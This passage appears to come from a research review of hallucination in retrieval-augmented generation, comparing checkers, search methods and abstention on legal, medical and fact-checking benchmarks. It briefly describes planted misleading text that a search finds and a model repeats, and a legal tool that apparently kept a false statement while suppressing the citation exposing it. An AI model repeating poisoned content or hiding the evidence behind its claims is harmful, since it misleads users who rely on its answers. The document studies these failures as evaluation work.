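A source can be real, current and relevant and still not justify a claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a US court rule that allows 30 days for an appeal. An answer that presents 30 days as the general rule is too broad, because the limit is 60 days in civil cases that involve the federal government. If a checker asked only how many days the rule allows, the reply would be 30 and the answer would pass. The paper argues that evaluations should also check whether the source applies to the place, date and type of case.

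People sometimes plant misleading text where a search is likely to find it, and a model may then repeat it with confidence. If the writer and the checker both read the planted passage, they will tend to agree on its false claim, even if the checker cannot see the writer's answer.

More searching does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues tested ToE on 200 false claims designed to mislead, some rewritten to be more convincing and others accompanied by planted text. They compared it with STEEL, an earlier system that searches the web in several rounds. With DeepSeek-V3.2, STEEL did no better on these claims than the model did without search, while ToE was right four times as often. With a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, STEEL was right on 14% of the claims, the model alone on 8% and ToE on 54%.

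Every claim in that set is false, so a system that tends to answer "false" has an advantage. Wang and colleagues also do not report separate results for the planted text. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) proposes isolating the effect of the documents by using only questions that a model already answers correctly from memory, then supplying accurate, misleading or mixed evidence. If the model then gets a question wrong, the evidence is the likely reason.

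### Documents that the search missed

Now suppose that the national government did pay for the footbridge and that its press release is in the collection, but the search did not return it. A checker that covers every kind of claim will flag the statement as unsupported, so the user will get a warning about a true statement.

Strong models often avoid these errors by not answering. In the tests in *IRB* (2026), every model did well when the five top-ranked passages included every document it needed. When any were missing, the share of correct answers fell sharply, mainly because the strongest models recognised that the passages were irrelevant and declined to answer. *IRB* concludes that improving the search now matters more than improving the model that reads the results.

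Changing the search method can alter the error rate substantially, and not always in the same direction. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested four models with two search methods on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a French-language civil code. BM25 matches keywords, and E5 compares embeddings. These were research set-ups, not commercial products. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

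| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

Switching from BM25 to E5 made GPT-5 worse on both sets of laws and GPT-4 better on both. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting model for MARCH's main runs, hallucinated in 30% to 48% of its answers.

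Das and colleagues counted contradicted claims separately. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, 5.3% of answers contained one, while 36.2% contained a hallucinated claim of any kind. Most of the flagged answers therefore seem to contain only claims that the evidence did not settle, and some of those claims may be true. But in five of the 16 combinations of model, search method and law, more answers contained a contradicted claim than a hallucinated claim of any kind. That would be impossible if Das and colleagues checked claims against the same text for both counts, so they may have used different texts.

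Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts graded two models' medical answers, and both models were less accurate with 16 retrieved passages than with none.

### Documents that disagree

When retrieved documents conflict, an answer can describe all of them correctly and still be wrong about which one counts. For example, Lexis+ AI reported that a federal appeals court had not settled what employees must prove in a certain kind of medical leave dispute. It cited conflicting decisions, but one was the appeals court's own recent ruling, which controls the matter, and the others were older rulings by lower courts. A checker would find real disagreement in these documents and could easily accept the answer, because rejecting it requires knowledge of how the courts rank.

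MARCH's majority vote can hide a conflict between documents. If three of five Checker replies take the cost from the council notice and two take a different figure from a newspaper, the vote returns only the first figure. Keeping both figures with their sources would let the system warn the user. The split could also come from a misreading, so the system would first have to confirm that both figures appear in the documents.

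*TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) compares a claim with each passage separately. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or insufficient, and the system lowers its confidence or withholds a verdict when the labels are mixed. This makes disagreement visible but leads to many withheld verdicts. On LIAR, a set of political claims, ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples scored higher than the system.

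Counting the documents on each side does not reliably resolve a conflict, because five newspapers may have copied the same mistaken press release. ToE's language model therefore records whether each document is an original report or a republication.

### What an answer leaves out

Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it an offence to sleep on state land without permission, and cited a court case. The description came from the court's account of the law, but the answer did not mention that the court had then struck the law down. A checker that checks each statement in the answer separately could find support for all of them in the case and miss the omission.

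Finding an omission requires a list of what the answer should contain. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* uses a list of "must-have" statements for each question and sorts them into three groups: those for which the model retrieved and cited the evidence, those for which it retrieved the evidence but did not use it, and those for which it never retrieved the evidence. A checklist written from the retrieved documents, like the one suggested for MARCH in the previous section, could reveal omissions in the second group but not the third.

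Questions that rest on a false assumption create a related problem. If a user asks why the council paid for repairs that the government actually paid for, a good answer corrects the mistake. Das and colleagues found hallucination especially common on such questions, although the commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested answered them more accurately than other kinds of question. MARCH's Checker doesn't receive the user's question, so it can't detect when an answer fails to correct a false assumption.

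### Conclusions that no passage states

According to the documents, the footbridge closed in March 2021 and reopened on 14 May 2022, so it was closed for about 14 months. The duration follows from two passages but appears in neither, so MARCH's strict Checker would reject it, just as it would reject a correct sum of two costs.

One remedy is to check the premises separately and then check the step that joins them. For the footbridge, a checker would confirm the two dates and a program would subtract one from the other. Gaddam and colleagues' system treats compound claims similarly. It splits "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024" into parts and writes a logical formula for combining the verdicts. Here, the formula makes the claim true only if every part is true.

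Errors build up as the number of parts grows. If a checker accepts each true premise 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a conclusion with $k$ premises with probability

$$
P(\text{accept}) = 0.95^k
$$

This is about 90% for two premises and 81% for four, so the checker rejects more correct conclusions as the reasoning gets longer. This may partly explain why MiniCheck trailed o1 on HoVer's multi-document claims, though that score combines wrong rejections with wrong acceptances.

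Allowing the Checker to infer more freely could lead it to accept more unsound conclusions. The misleading range of percentages in the Guadeloupe answer was also a conclusion from two passages, and the Checker should not have accepted it. Arithmetic is the easiest kind of inference to allow safely because a program can repeat the calculation exactly, though the program can't determine whether two figures describe the same group of patients.

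### A separate search for the checker

In MARCH, the Checker gets the same documents as the Solver, so it also lacks any information the search missed. It could run its own search instead. The Proposer's questions would make good queries because they are more specific than the user's request. For example, if a user asks for the history of a footbridge, the Proposer might ask how much its repairs cost.

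If two searches each independently miss a needed document 30% of the time, both miss it only 9% of the time. The benefit is smaller if both searches fail for the same reason, such as a badly scanned page. A second search can also bring in new false documents.

A second search also changes what the check tests. If the search finds the government's press release, the claim about who paid is true, but the documents given to the Solver still don't support it. The system should add the press release to the answer as a source so that the user can trace the claim. For some questions, outside evidence is irrelevant. An employee who asks what a contract requires needs the terms of that contract, even if most similar contracts differ.

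The direct evidence on extra searching is limited. *Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025) tested a RAG system with a collection of only 57 documents. Adding a web search for questions with no good match in the collection increased the average time per question from 5.2 to 6.0 seconds. The system used the web for 40% of 25 ordinary and borderline questions, but it still refused to answer 40% of them.

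Combining the web search with two verifiers and adjustable thresholds appeared to cut refusals to 2%. The combined system took 23.4 seconds per question, and Krishnan attributes much of the delay to extra modules for measuring hallucination. The drop in refusals is hard to trust because this system was tested on 50 questions, including attacks, instead of the original 25. Krishnan also found that the two verifiers labelled refusals as "unsupported" instead of "abstained", so some of the drop may be a change of label. The system's recorded hallucination rate of 40% makes this more plausible.

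The sources a checker can search may matter more than how often it searches. When Wang and colleagues removed Wikipedia and fact-checking sites from ToE, its accuracy on their 30 hand-collected claims fell from 80.0% to 56.6%, and its average number of steps per claim rose from 5.4 to 7.8. Removing any other group of sources reduced accuracy less. A company using its own files has no fact-checking site to consult, so it would need to identify its most reliable records itself.

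### Checking the sources

*ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores the credibility of retrieved documents, and of individual facts taken from them, before the system uses them. The model could recognise a false statement about a famous company, but it would probably have no basis for detecting a plausible misprint in a council notice.

Dates and permissions are easier to check. *AuditKIT* (2026) includes seven RAG checks that do not need a language model. They test, for example, whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, whether the user was allowed to see them, and whether the system retrieved a complete set of evidence and kept it in the prompt. These checks should take little compute, but someone must first record the dates and permissions and specify which documents make a complete set.

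Filtering out bad sources can do harm if it happens after the answer is written. Magesh and colleagues often found that Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and then suppressed the citation because Westlaw had marked the case as bad law. The false statement stayed in the answer without the link that would have exposed it.

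### Withholding an answer and asking a person

Withholding the answer is the safest response when the right document is missing, and Demir's study measures how often models do this. Each of its 5,314 items contains a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of the earlier case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model has to choose the missing holding from five options or answer "none". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case, so "none" was correct.

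| Model | Picks a holding when none is right (%) | Chooses "none" when a holding is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| pplx-decider | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 38.1 | 7.2 |

Jev and pplx-decider are decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of text. A user can make them more or less cautious by changing the probability at which they choose "none".

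Results for Qwen3-8B, a model Li and colleagues also trained with MARCH, show that a small model can learn when to withhold an answer. Training took about 90 minutes on one GPU with 10,000 labelled items. Similar training data for a RAG checker would be easy to make by removing the passage that contains a figure. Rewarding the reply "Cannot answer" on these items could counteract the incentive to guess that MARCH's reward creates.

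Demir also tested a rule that accepts Gemini's choice only when pplx-decider picks the same one, and otherwise sends the item to a person. Per 1,000 items, wrong citations fell from 184 to 94, while needless reviews rose from 30 to 127. Pplx-decider often picks a wrong holding by itself, but the rule still reduces wrong citations because the two models often make different mistakes. Two roles of the same model would probably share more mistakes.

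Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on $k$, the cost of a wrong citation relative to a needless review:

$$
94k + 127 < 184k + 30 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad k > \frac{97}{90} \approx 1.08
$$

The rule is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review, which seems certain in a court filing. The second model added only about 1% to the computing bill, but people's time costs far more. If each review took five minutes, the 97 extra reviews would take about eight hours. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times worse than a needless review, the best rule for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less but sent more than half of all items to a person.

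Reviewers also need flags that are usually right. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a comparison of citation checkers in which the checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. A list of flagged claims doesn't show omissions, so *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing reviewers what a summary left out as well as what it failed to support.

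Without a reliable way to choose which answers need review, a lawyer has to check every statement and citation, which uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save. Longer answers take longer to check, and in the study by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Experts also disagree about some answers. When another grader applied the same written criteria to 48 of the answers, the two verdicts matched for 85.4%.
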